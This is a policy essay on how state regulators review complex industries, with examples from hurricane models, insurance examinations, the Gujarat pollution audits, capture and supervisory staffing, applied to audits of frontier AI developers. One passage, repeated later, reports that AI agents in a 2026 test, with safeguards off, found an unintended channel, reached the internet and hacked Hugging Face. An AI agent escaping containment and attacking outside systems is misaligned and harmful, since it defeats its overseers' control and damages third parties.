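After Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers in 1992, companies began to set prices with computer models that simulate thousands of storms. Checking such a model takes meteorologists, engineers, statisticians and programmers, and no insurance department employed all of them. In 1995 Florida created the Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to check the models. An insurer that uses a hurricane model in a home insurance filing must choose one the commission has accepted and may not adjust its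 results. The insurance regulator still has the final say on rates (*Fla. Stat. 627.0628*).

The commission has 12 seats for officials, actuaries and professors, and relies on a Professional Team of 11 outside experts who work under contract. It revises its standards every two years, and its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) lists 38. They cover storm tracks, building damage, insurance losses and software security, and two concern modelers' use of AI. Each standard lists what the experts will check, so a company knows what to prepare.

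A *Professional Team Report* (2025) on Moody's, one of the modelers, describes a typical visit. Moody's submitted its model in November 2024, and in January the commission found two gaps in the paperwork. The team sent its questions in a letter. In March, five experts and a staff member spent four days with 31 people from the company's side. They went through the standards one by one, looking at flowcharts, the storm record and the résumés of new employees. They also reviewed a 1.2% rise in projected losses, which came mainly from Moody's updated estimate of how often storms would occur.

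The team made similar visits that year to Karen Clark & Company, Verisk, Cotality, Impact Forecasting and the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model group. The six reviews took 24 days on site between February and May. If each needed five experts, as at Moody's, the site visits took 120 person-days, or about half of one person's working year. Preparation and follow-up add to this, but the total is still small for a close look at every hurricane model in use in the state.

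Modelers cooperate partly because the law protects their secrets. Since 2005 the commission has been able to discuss trade secrets in closed session and keep them out of the public record. The modeler controls the secret material, and anyone who takes notes must hand them over before leaving the room. An AI developer could accept terms like these for a safety test that would be dangerous to publish.

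Because of the same secrecy, team members' contracts forbid them to discuss proprietary information with the commissioners, who cast the votes and have to question the modeler themselves. Commissioners therefore need some expertise of their own, but in November 2025 five of the 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in statistics, meteorology and computer systems. The commission needs seven members for a vote, so it could not hold one without all seven remaining members.

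Even a thorough review doesn't settle which model is right. The commission accepted all six models from the 2025 visits, and accepted models can give quite different losses for the same houses. An insurer that wants to charge more can look for a model that supports the higher price. Jessica Weinkle and Roger Pielke Jr. argued in 2017 that modelers have to choose among conflicting scientific theories, so there is no single true measure of hurricane risk for a regulator to find. The commission is still worth having because it can catch bad data and faulty code.

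### Examiners on the insurer's bill

An insurance department short of examiners can hire an accounting or actuarial firm and send the bill to the insurer. The department picks the contractor, decides what to examine and receives the findings. Delaware's department had more contractors than permanent staff in 2020 and could hardly supervise its many insurers without them.

Because the insurer pays for the examination, the department has little reason to watch the cost. Suppose an examination should take 900 hours at $200 an hour, or $180,000. If the contractor spends another 200 hours on it, the insurer pays $40,000 more and the department's budget doesn't change. Insurers have complained about this for years, and the complaint is partly justified. A department can limit the problem by agreeing on a budget in advance and putting one of its own employees in charge of the examination.

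That employee also has to be good enough to recognize poor work. A contractor that sells consulting to other insurers may not want a reputation for being harsh. Its staff also take what they learn about the company with them when they leave. A department that uses contractors for everything can end up with no one able to judge their work.

The department at least chooses the examiner. A firm that chooses its own can press for a softer report. The Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ hired the consultants PwC to review its payments involving countries under sanctions, and the results went to regulators. New York's Department of Financial Services found that PwC, under pressure from the bank, had softened its report by removing material about instructions to strip identifying details from payments. In 2014 PwC agreed to pay $25 million and to stay out of some consulting work in New York for two years.

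### Ratings that insurers can shop for

Insurers' capital requirements depend partly on private judgments of this kind, because somebody has to grade the risk of each bond. The NAIC's own analysts grade some of them. For most of the rest, the NAIC automatically converts a rating from an approved rating firm into a grade, which saves the states a lot of work.

Any investor can see and dispute the rating on a public bond, but the rating on a private loan may appear only in a confidential letter. The borrower or investor chooses and pays the rating firm, and both may prefer a high grade. Under the capital formula for life insurers, a $100 million bond rated BBB requires about $1.5 million in capital before other adjustments, while one rated BB, three notches lower, requires about $4.5 million.

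NAIC analysts compared private ratings on 109 investments with their own grades and found that the private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average. The gap was wider for small rating firms than for large ones. Insurers had 2,850 privately rated holdings in 2019 and 8,152 in 2023.

Rating firms objected that 109 investments were too few and did not represent the market. The objection is fair, since the sample equals only about 1.3% of the 2023 total. It may also be skewed. An insurer that is happy with the NAIC's grade has no reason to pay for another, so investments with both grades may be the ones on which the NAIC and the rating firms disagree most. The NAIC took the study off its website in 2025, saying the analysis needed clarifying.

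The figure of 2.74 is therefore a poor estimate of the gap across all private ratings. But if disappointed insurers are paying for a second opinion after a low grade, as the objection assumes, they are doing what regulators fear. The study also does not prove that the NAIC's analysts were right and the rating firms wrong. The analysts may simply be stricter, and it will take years of default data to find out.

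Since January 2026 the NAIC's analysts have been able to challenge a rating that differs from their own by three notches or more. This lets a small team concentrate on the worst cases. But the analysts can't challenge a rating that is two notches too generous, and insurers now know the threshold.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test, in the Indian state of Gujarat, of pollution audits in which someone other than the audited firm chose and paid the auditor. Nobody has run such a test for private ratings.

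Gujarat's pollution board regulates about 20,000 plants. Since 1996 the most polluting ones have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the board. The board certified audit teams, reviewed them every two years, barred firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, and could disqualify a firm for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

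The economists worked with the board on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

- Chance decided which auditor a plant got, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
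- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The economists call these repeat visits *back-checks*.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely they matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also back-checked plants under the old rules. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the legal maximum, and "particulates" means soot and dust from the plants' boilers.

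| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as legal, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of plants over the particulate limit, while 59% were over it in the back-checks. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. This improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones.

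Auditors under the new rules reported pollution 0.10 standard deviations higher than the others did. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Yet in a separate survey about six months after the last audits, actual pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

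The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, since the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%. It did so in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold.

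Duflo and colleagues changed every part of the scheme at once, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. They also warn that two years may be too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and very tentatively estimate the benefit at $7,300. But the auditors' pay came from money raised for the study, so a government copying the scheme would need a levy.

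The economists knew of no market in which someone other than the audited company hired the auditor. State insurance examinations come close to being such a market, because the department chooses the contractor and the insurer only pays.

### Rules for auditing AI developers

The experiment, together with the failures in banking and credit ratings, suggests five rules for audits of frontier developers:

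1. **The state assigns the auditor.** Learning a developer's systems takes time, so an assignment should last two or three years before the auditor rotates.
2. **Developers pay a fixed fee into a common fund.** The fee has to cover the full cost of testing, or auditors will cut corners.
3. **A second team repeats some of the tests without warning.** It should not compete for the same audit contracts.
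4. **The state gets the findings when the developer does.** This would have made it harder for a bank to edit PwC's report before regulators saw it.
5. **Inaccurate auditors lose work, and bad findings cost the developer something.** Without a likely penalty, even an honest audit may change very little.

With so few developers, the third rule needs adjusting. Suppose there are five audits a year, each with 50 test results, and one auditor has falsified five of its results. If the second team repeats one whole audit, it has a 20% chance of picking the bad one. If it instead repeats ten random results from each audit, the work is the same, but the chance of finding at least one false result is

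1 − (45/50 × 44/49 × … × 36/41) = 69%

Paying auditors for accuracy assumes that repeating a test reliably exposes a false result. That was nearly true of pollution, which has standard instruments and a legal limit, but two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Accuracy pay would work better for narrower facts, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised in its safety framework and whether the logs match the published results. Detailed standards like Florida's would make more of the audit a check of such facts.

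Finding auditors may be harder than writing the rules. Random assignment does little to keep auditors independent if only two or three firms can do the work, and even less if their staff hope to work for a developer. A state might have to start with a small pool of university and nonprofit testers and pay enough to attract others.

Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* describes the requirement as independent verification of key disclosures. Auditing disclosures makes sense because a second team can check many of them against records. But an audit limited to disclosures could confirm that a developer described its safety program accurately even if the program was inadequate.

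Formal independence also does not guarantee honest audits. Gujarat's auditors were certified outside firms that faced term limits and possible disqualification, but they still filed false reports. If Illinois developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies normally do, the audits will fail the first two rules however strictly the state defines a conflict of interest.

Illinois could still act on the third rule by repeating some of the tests itself. Some evidence from Gujarat suggests that auditors whose work had recently been back-checked became more accurate, even at plants that still hired and paid them. That evidence is tentative, but spot checks are cheap compared with taking over the whole audit market.

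New York may go further and require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, a proposal described in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026). The state could then revoke a dishonest auditor's licence, but that power would be useful only if the state could detect the dishonesty.

### Sharing confidential reports among states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI (KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws*), so their offices may separately read much of the same material. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

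Narayan is mainly concerned about models that developers use internally before release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, most of them running an unreleased model, with some safeguards switched off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A state that relied on public documents would learn about such a risk late, if at all.

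The most likely platform is NMLS, which state regulators use to license mortgage lenders and money transmitters. Its legal advantages matter as much as its technical ones. NMLS's *MSB Call Report Information Sharing* describes a federal law that lets state and federal officials who oversee mortgages or financial services share material on the system without losing its confidentiality or legal privilege.

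New York is well placed to start because its AI office is part of a financial regulator. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that regulator can already share reports of critical safety incidents with other government bodies at its discretion.

In California, however, developers send incident reports and summaries of their risk assessments to Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office. Cal OES does not oversee mortgages or financial services, so the federal protection may not cover what it sends or receives. A court might also doubt that a law about financial firms covers a report on an AI model. Until those questions are settled, a written agreement between the states, backed by confidentiality laws in each, would be slower to arrange but safer.

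The list of readers would also have to be short, to limit the risk of leaks. Sending the same document to three offices saves little if each has to find its own expert to interpret it. The states would gain more by sharing the analysis too, as they do with the NAIC's model reviews. One office could write a technical assessment of each report, and the others could spend their time on the remaining questions.

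## Capture: how regulators come to serve the regulated, and what limits it

A careful examination achieves little if the official who reads the report would rather not upset the company. This is usually called capture, a word people apply to almost any decision they consider too kind to an industry. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it more strictly. Regulation must repeatedly move away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and the industry must have deliberately worked to make that happen. As Wallach notes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, they concede that probably no case meets this definition without controversy. People disagree too much about what the public interest requires.

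An industry can gain this kind of influence through money and jobs, knowledge that the regulator lacks, the volume of material it submits, or seats on the regulator's board. Each route needs a different remedy; a ban on gifts, for example, does not help an insurance department whose staff cannot understand a pricing model.

### Money and jobs

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out and prices up. The politicians who provide it need votes and money, which an industry can supply. Customers may lose more in total, but like the households paying an extra $13 a year for electricity, they rarely organize. In at least six of the 11 states that elect their insurance commissioner, insurers and their employees were the top donors over a decade, according to Route Fifty's *When Insurers and the State Commissioners Who Regulate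 Them Get Too Close* (2016).

Ohio had a much cruder case. In January 2019 the electricity company FirstEnergy paid about $4.3 million to a firm controlled by Sam Randazzo, a lawyer who soon became chairman of the state's utility commission. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, FirstEnergy admitted it had paid him to act in its interest as chairman and accepted a $230 million penalty. Randazzo denied wrongdoing and died in 2024, before his trial.

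FirstEnergy wanted, among other things, to avoid a rate case due in 2024, which it expected to reduce its revenue. The commission dropped the requirement in November 2019. Little in Randazzo's background had suggested he would favor a utility, since he had spent years representing large industrial customers, who usually oppose utilities in rate cases.

A job offer is harder to trace than a payment, because nobody has to mention it while the official is in office. Tenekedjieva (2021), in *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, looked for the effects of such offers in the careers of 271 insurance commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018. About 37% later worked in insurance. She compared this group with other commissioners in the same state, allowing for national changes from year to year and for each department's budget, financial staff and number of insurers. In the table,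 an "early" examination is one within four years of the previous one.

| | Average | Under commissioners who later joined the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Financial examinations per state each year | 29.6 | 3.1 to 3.8 fewer |
| Chance of an early examination in a given year | 11% | 1.5 points lower |
| Examinations that force an insurer to correct its accounts | 34% | 2.4 points lower |

Commissioners who later worked in insurance were less likely than others to order an early examination after an insurer's capital had fallen, and they did not make up for it with harsher penalties. This counts against the explanation that they needed fewer examinations because they knew the industry and spotted trouble sooner. In their second-to-last year in office they examined more companies, though no more strictly, and Tenekedjieva suspects that some of these visits served as introductions.

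Her most dramatic estimate, that lenient commissioners may cause customers to overpay by up to $27 billion a year, is also her weakest. It rests on a finding that an insurer's sales fall by 37% in the year after an examination forces a correction. Customers who leave an insurer after bad news would mostly buy a similar policy elsewhere, so the lost sales are a poor measure of overpayment.

Grace and Phillips (2008), in *Regulator performance, regulatory environment and outcomes*, found that car insurance cost only slightly more under regulators who later joined the industry. According to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks such moves, the largest effect came from commissioners who later sought higher political office. They may have wanted campaign support more than a job in the industry.

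Some studies even find that officials who want private-sector jobs are tougher. Tenekedjieva cites research that found this among lawyers at the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, though patent examiners were lenient with likely employers. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that regulators who move between government and business enforce more strictly than their colleagues and manage more complex rules.

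Much of the difference probably comes from what the next employer is looking for. A law firm wants skill, which a government lawyer can show by winning hard cases. An insurer may want someone regulators like. Among the former commissioners whose insurance jobs Tenekedjieva could classify, 54% had worked in government relations.

### Knowledge that only the firm has

A regulator with no thought of money or a future job may still give a company most of what it wants. The political scientist Nolan McCarty modeled how this happens in *Complexity, capacity, and capture*, a chapter on financial reform, and later in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). The later version works roughly like this:

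1. A legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm.
2. The firm understands what different rules would do. The agency does not, and it can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself.
3. The firm decides how much to invest in its own safeguards.
4. The agency accepts the firm's approach or imposes another, whose effects it cannot predict well.

The more complex the field, the riskier it is for the agency to act independently of the firm, so its decisions move closer to what the firm wants.

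A simplified example with invented numbers shows why deferring can be rational. Suppose the ideal rule would cost the public nothing, while the firm's own plan, which skimps on safety, would cost the public $9 million a year. If the agency writes a rule without understanding the product, the rule will be wrong and cost $25 million. The agency should then accept the firm's plan, even though it dislikes the plan and owes the firm nothing. In a simpler field, where a mistaken rule costs only $4 million, the agency should write its own.

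The agency can accept or reject the firm's plan but cannot redesign it. If the agency has staff with some chance of finding the ideal rule, it will reject any plan that is worse than what it expects to achieve alone.

| Chance that staff find the ideal rule | Expected cost if the agency writes the rule | Cost of the plan the firm can get accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $25 million | $9 million |
| 40% | $15 million | $9 million |
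| 80% | $5 million | $5 million |

In this example, extra skill makes no difference until the chance of success passes 64%, because until then the agency still does better by deferring. Beyond that point, the firm has to improve its offer because it knows the agency could write a rule, so the public gains even if the agency never writes one. A legislature that pays for half of the expertise an agency needs may therefore get very little for its money.

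In McCarty's model, a firm does less safety work if it expects a hostile agency to use that work against it. The legislature may then prefer an agency that sympathizes with the industry.

Wallach doubts the model's assumptions that an agency could learn a rule's true effects if it spent enough and that the firm fully understands the harm it causes. The second is especially doubtful for frontier AI. OpenAI, for example, did not plan for its test agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. When a developer misjudges its own risks, its plan could cost the public far more than the $9 million in the example. That weakens the case for deferring to the developer, but it doesn't make the agency's own task any easier.

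Regulators who depend on a company's knowledge are also in constant contact with its people. In Carpenter and Moss's book, James Kwak describes what he calls cultural capture, in which regulators can come to identify with the people they regulate, defer to their status or simply want to avoid an unpleasant conversation.

Some capture is visible in emails between Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and California's state utility commission. In 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. The city later went to court for records of the company's dealings with the commission, and tens of thousands of emails eventually became public. They showed PG&E executives privately discussing pending business with commissioners and senior staff. In early 2014 one executive lobbied over which judge would hear a large gas rate case, and a commissioner who had spent most of his career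 as a lawyer for a consumer group offered to do what he could.

PG&E dismissed three executives, and in 2018 the commission approved a $97.5 million penalty for improper contacts. The emails show that PG&E could discuss a case with the people deciding it, while its opponents had to put their arguments in writing. They do not prove that friendliness caused the explosion or changed every decision they mention.

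### Too much information

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), describes how companies can give regulators too much information, although regulators usually complain of getting too little. An agency that makes a rule has to consider the comments it receives, and a court may overturn the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. A company therefore has good reason to send every study and technical quibble it can find, and the law doesn't require it to sort the important points from the rest. In a 2011 version of the article, Wagner adds that only well-informed insiders can understand the resulting decisions, so outsiders can no longer check them.

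If a company submits 20,000 pages to an office with a small staff, a specialist who reads 40 pages an hour needs 500 hours, more than a quarter of her working year, to read them once. Nonprofits that might help her have to read the same pages. A later study by Wagner and two colleagues of about 90 federal air pollution rules found that industry sent roughly four-fifths of the comments and public interest groups sent about 4%. That imbalance is evidence that industry can keep up better than public interest groups can, but it does not show that the agency gave in to industry.

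Nicholas Bagley, writing for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, argues that procedural requirements meant to prevent capture discourage it less directly than people assume and sometimes make it worse. Every extra chance to comment is also a chance to delay, which the party with the most lawyers can use best.

A regulator can limit the volume of material companies send it by deciding what form submissions take, as insurance departments do with financial statements. An AI office could set a page limit for the main document and require an index of the evidence behind each claim. It should still be able to ask for everything else, because a company could use the page limit as a reason to leave out damaging information.

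### When the trade regulates itself

Doctors and dentists hold most of the seats on the boards that regulate them, so they do not have to influence their regulator from outside. North Carolina's dental board had one consumer member, one hygienist and six practicing dentists elected by other dentists. In the early 2000s, kiosks and salons began to whiten teeth for less than dentists charged, and dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and rarely about injuries. Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, some of which warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, and the cheaper services left the state.

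The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, treated this as a group of competitors shutting out rivals. The board claimed immunity from antitrust law as a state agency. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. It held that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates is immune only when the state actively supervises it. A politically accountable official must be able to review the board's decisions and overturn them.

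The dissenting justices thought the board was plainly a state agency. They also asked how courts would decide what counts as control, and when a dentist is active enough in the market to have a conflict of interest. Those are fair questions, and states still have reason to want dentists' knowledge on a dental board.

The ruling addresses only one of the two dangers of self-regulation. Antitrust law can stop a board from being too hard on outsiders who compete with its members, but it offers little help when the board is too soft on the members themselves, as when a medical board lets a dangerous surgeon keep practicing.

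### Leniency without capture

State and federal supervisors take turns examining the safety of many state-chartered banks, with an examination every 12 or 18 months. Because the law fixes the rotation, federal examiners are no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank is in trouble. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation to compare the grades that both gave the same banks, on the same five-point scale, from 1996 to 2010.

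Federal examiners lowered a bank's grade almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners raised it more often. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgment. States that were more lenient than the federal examiners also had higher bank failure rates.

The 2013 version of the study found no support for the idea that revolving doors made state examiners lenient, though their leniency looks like a textbook case of capture and an earlier abstract gave capture as part of the explanation. Examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high and in states that lacked money and skilled staff. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reported that state regulators disputed some of the data and complained that two of the four economists worked in the Federal Reserve system. The complaint about affiliation deserves some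 weight, but it does not explain why leniency followed local unemployment so closely.

The study is consistent with Tenekedjieva's, since she compared successive commissioners in the same state, while Agarwal and colleagues compared state examiners with federal ones. An official who spares a weak bank to protect local jobs may be making an expensive mistake. Hiring more examiners might correct it, but a stricter ethics law would not.

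Elections are another cause of capture. Leverty and Grace found in *Do elections delay regulatory action?* (2018) that before an election, elected insurance commissioners delay action against failing insurers more than appointed ones do.

Even proven corruption may not explain a policy. Officials at the federal agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill had taken gifts and bribes. But Christopher Carrigan, another contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, found that the agency's push for more drilling had broad public support at the time.

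Reiss (2014) argues that people who call close relations between regulators and industry "capture" condemn those relations before looking at their benefits. One such benefit is often industry experience. Martin Grace, an insurance economist, told Leader's Edge (2015) that even sophisticated business people do not understand insurance, and he considered a background in it a big plus for a commissioner. McCarty's model supports him up to a point, since an agency without knowledge has to defer to the industry. An office that refused to hire anyone from the industry would prevent capture through its staff's industry ties, but it would risk capture through their lack of knowledge.

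### How well the safeguards work

*Cooling-off laws*, which restrict the work that officials may do after leaving office, have better evidence behind them than most safeguards. Tenekedjieva found 14 changes to such laws in 12 states between 2000 and 2017, and all but one made the rules stricter. Most of the changes limited lobbying the official's old department or representing others before it. They covered state officials in general, so a lenient insurance commissioner was probably not the reason legislatures passed them.

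After the rules tightened, commissioners who later joined the industry carried out more examinations. Before the change, their examinations of large insurers were 4.1 percentage points less likely than other commissioners' to force a correction, but afterward the difference disappeared. This suggests that the prospect of a job, not just temperament, had made them lenient.

Twelve states are a small sample, and Tenekedjieva warns that the period was too short to show whether the laws discourage good candidates early in their careers. Officials can also leave before stricter rules take effect. Florida's insurance commissioner left on 28 December 2022 and joined a lobbying firm, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2023). Days later, the state's lobbying ban for former agency heads increased from two years to six.

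Contact logs have a weaker record. California already required companies to report many private conversations about pending cases within three working days, but PG&E failed to report some of them. The rule relied on the companies to report, though they had the most reason not to. A log kept by the agency should be harder to evade, because an auditor can compare it with officials' calendars and messages.

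*Public members* seem to do little by themselves to limit capture. North Carolina's dental board had one, who could not have outvoted the dentists, and Law and Hansen found no clear effect of public oversight on discipline by medical boards. A lay member also depends on the professionals on the board to explain the case, so she is in the same position as McCarty's uninformed agency.

*Consumer advocates* appear to get measurable results where they have legal rights and a budget, since utility commissions allow lower returns when they are present. The NAIC pays for a small group of consumer advocates to attend its meetings, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Drinks, dinners, junkets and jobs* (2016). These advocates can argue at the meetings but, unlike an intervenor in a rate case, they cannot demand an insurer's documents.

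*Outside review* exposed or stopped the misconduct in all three state cases. Federal investigators uncovered the Ohio payment, a city's lawsuit helped reveal the California emails, and a federal agency challenged the dental board. Routine review can also work. When state and federal examiners alternated, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital after the federal examiners' turn. But the second reviewer needs the power to keep its findings from being reversed. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient overall when banks switched from having both examiners every period to alternating between them, partly because state examiners reversed some of the federal downgrades.

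### A small pool of AI experts

The people who can judge a frontier model's safety tests mostly work for a few developers, nonprofits and universities, and they change jobs often. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) on California's frontier AI law, lists 13 writers and five advisers. According to notes beside their names, one writer has since moved to Cal OES, the state office that receives developers' incident reports, and another to Anthropic. One adviser is now at OpenAI.

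Such moves are not evidence of bias, but an AI office will have to recruit from this group and will lose people to it. New laws may speed up the losses. Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that firms appointed 10% to 29% more former regulators than average after a large increase in regulation.

A long ban on working for any AI company would deter many of the best candidates, because they would have almost nowhere else to work afterward. The insurance evidence suggests treating the head of the office differently from its technical staff. Developers would value a former director mainly for contacts, so a ban of several years on lobbying for developers or advising them makes sense. An engineer can impress a future employer by finding a serious flaw in its model, so a ban of a year or two on representing developers before the office is probably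 enough.

Staff hired from a developer may still own shares in it, and if the company is private, they may be unable to sell them. The office could bar them from work on that company until they have sold their shares and at least a year has passed since they left. If two of an office's five technical staff came from the same developer, this rule would leave only three to review its filings. An agreement to borrow a reviewer from another state's office would help, provided that the reviewer had not come from the same developer.

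## What more staff, better pay and secure funding change

An agency that hires more people will usually read more filings and close more complaints, but it is harder to tell whether companies behave better as a result. Regulators send extra staff where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison of heavily and lightly supervised companies can make supervision look useless or even harmful. The clearest evidence comes from an agency that lost most of its supervisors for a reason unrelated to the companies they oversaw.

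### The supervisors who would not move to Dallas

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mainly for homes. The bank in Little Rock covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. In September 1983 it moved to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach by air. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) uses the move as a natural experiment, and an earlier draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018), gives the details.

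The bank offered employees little help with moving, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Most of the 11 who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Two field supervisors were left to cover nearly 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles. A few years later, three institutions per supervisor was considered normal. The number of examinations fell by 28%, and many took part of a day instead of several days. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

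Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered savings and loans in the five states with those elsewhere in the country that followed the same rules. In the table, "riskier property lending" means loans for commercial buildings and construction, plus investments in subsidiaries that were allowed to do business that the parent was not.

| | Change relative to other districts |
|---|---|
| Riskier property lending, share of assets | +3.5 to 5 points on average; over 7 points by the end of 1985 |
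| Total assets | 15% to 21% faster growth |
| Reported capital, share of assets | +0.2 to 0.4 points |
| Capital without accounting devices, share of assets | about −1 point |

These firms looked slightly safer on paper, but only because they counted items such as goodwill and deferred losses as capital. A regulator who read their filings but never visited could have thought they were improving.

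The oil boom and bust in Texas and Louisiana during these years probably doesn't fully explain the risky lending. Savings and loans in Arkansas, which had little oil, took more risks than those in neighboring Missouri, which had different supervisors. Leaving out Texas hardly changed the results. The Home Loan Bank did not supervise commercial banks, and those in the five states showed no similar shift.

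The extra risk-taking stopped when supervision returned. In early 1986 the other eleven districts agreed to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. The visitors knew almost nothing about the local firms, but enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year, and staff made more than 500 criminal referrals.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse caused about 24 extra failures and cost the federal insurance fund $5.4 billion. This estimate is rougher than the others. They calculated from failures elsewhere that the added risks raised a firm's chance of failing by about five percentage points, from a base of 26%. That increase implies about 24 extra failures among nearly 500 institutions, but they measured the risks only at the roughly 170 with federal charters. For those alone, the same calculation gives eight or nine failures.

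The evidence of delay is more direct. Savings and loans that failed in the district were about three times as likely as those that failed elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital level a year earlier. Their failures also cost the insurance fund about 30 cents more per dollar of assets.

### Smaller changes in attention

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, studies smaller differences in supervision than the gap between a full staff and almost none, a choice few legislatures will ever face. Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in their district, so a bank may get more attention than an equally large one whose district has bigger banks. The banks that got more attention had 15% to 25% lower rates of bad loans. Having 20% more supervisory hours was associated with earnings that were 9% to 10% less volatile.

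*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2022) used data on the work hours of Federal Reserve supervisors and also found that supervision affects risk. After 2008 the Federal Reserve moved staff from other banks to the largest ones, and average risk across all banks rose. The move may still have been right, because the failure of a very large bank does the most damage.

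The pattern seen in Dallas also appeared elsewhere. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, found that banks lent more and took more risk after their local supervisory office closed, and that more of them failed in the 2008–09 crisis.

The effects in other industries probably run in the same direction but differ in size. Deposit insurance lets a bank's owners take risks partly with other people's money, so banks may react unusually strongly when supervision is absent. Bank supervisors can also measure capital and press a board to change what the bank is doing. An AI office has no equivalent of a capital ratio, and hiring more staff would not give it the power to order changes.

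The savings and loans do resemble AI developers in one respect. New laws in 1980 and 1982 had allowed them to make kinds of loans that were unfamiliar to most of their managers, so they were learning a new business just as they lost their supervisors.

### What understaffed utility commissions leave undone

Reviews of state agencies cannot isolate the effect of staffing this well, but they show which work gets dropped. In Texas, the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Executive Summary of Sunset Staff Report* (2022) called the utility commission "woefully under-resourced". The legislature added water companies to the commission's duties in 2013 without enough money to regulate them, and gave it much more to do after the 2021 storm.

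The Texas Tribune reported that by February 2022, almost a third of the commission's staff had worked there for less than two years. Turnover among its lawyers reached roughly 40% between 2020 and 2022, and even the regulated companies worried that the lawyers lacked experience. The commission also lacked a team to analyze industry data and kept poor records of its own work. The full *PUC, ERCOT and OPUC Staff Report* (2022) found that it did not collect adequate data on how long different kinds of rate cases took, and that some core divisions lacked comprehensive written procedures. Improving records and writing manuals would take much less work than building a new team of engineers.

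The review did not examine how well utilities had prepared for extreme weather, so it cannot show that a larger commission would have prevented the blackouts.

The Sunset commission's members asked legislators to consider paying for a data team and more engineers, according to *PUC ERCOT and OPUC Commission Decisions* (2023). The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Workforce Plan* shows that average headcount rose from 244 in fiscal 2024 to 268 in fiscal 2025, while turnover fell from 9.4% to 7.8%. The utility commission has managed to hire experienced engineers, but it still loses lawyers who know utility law to private employers and replaces them with beginners.

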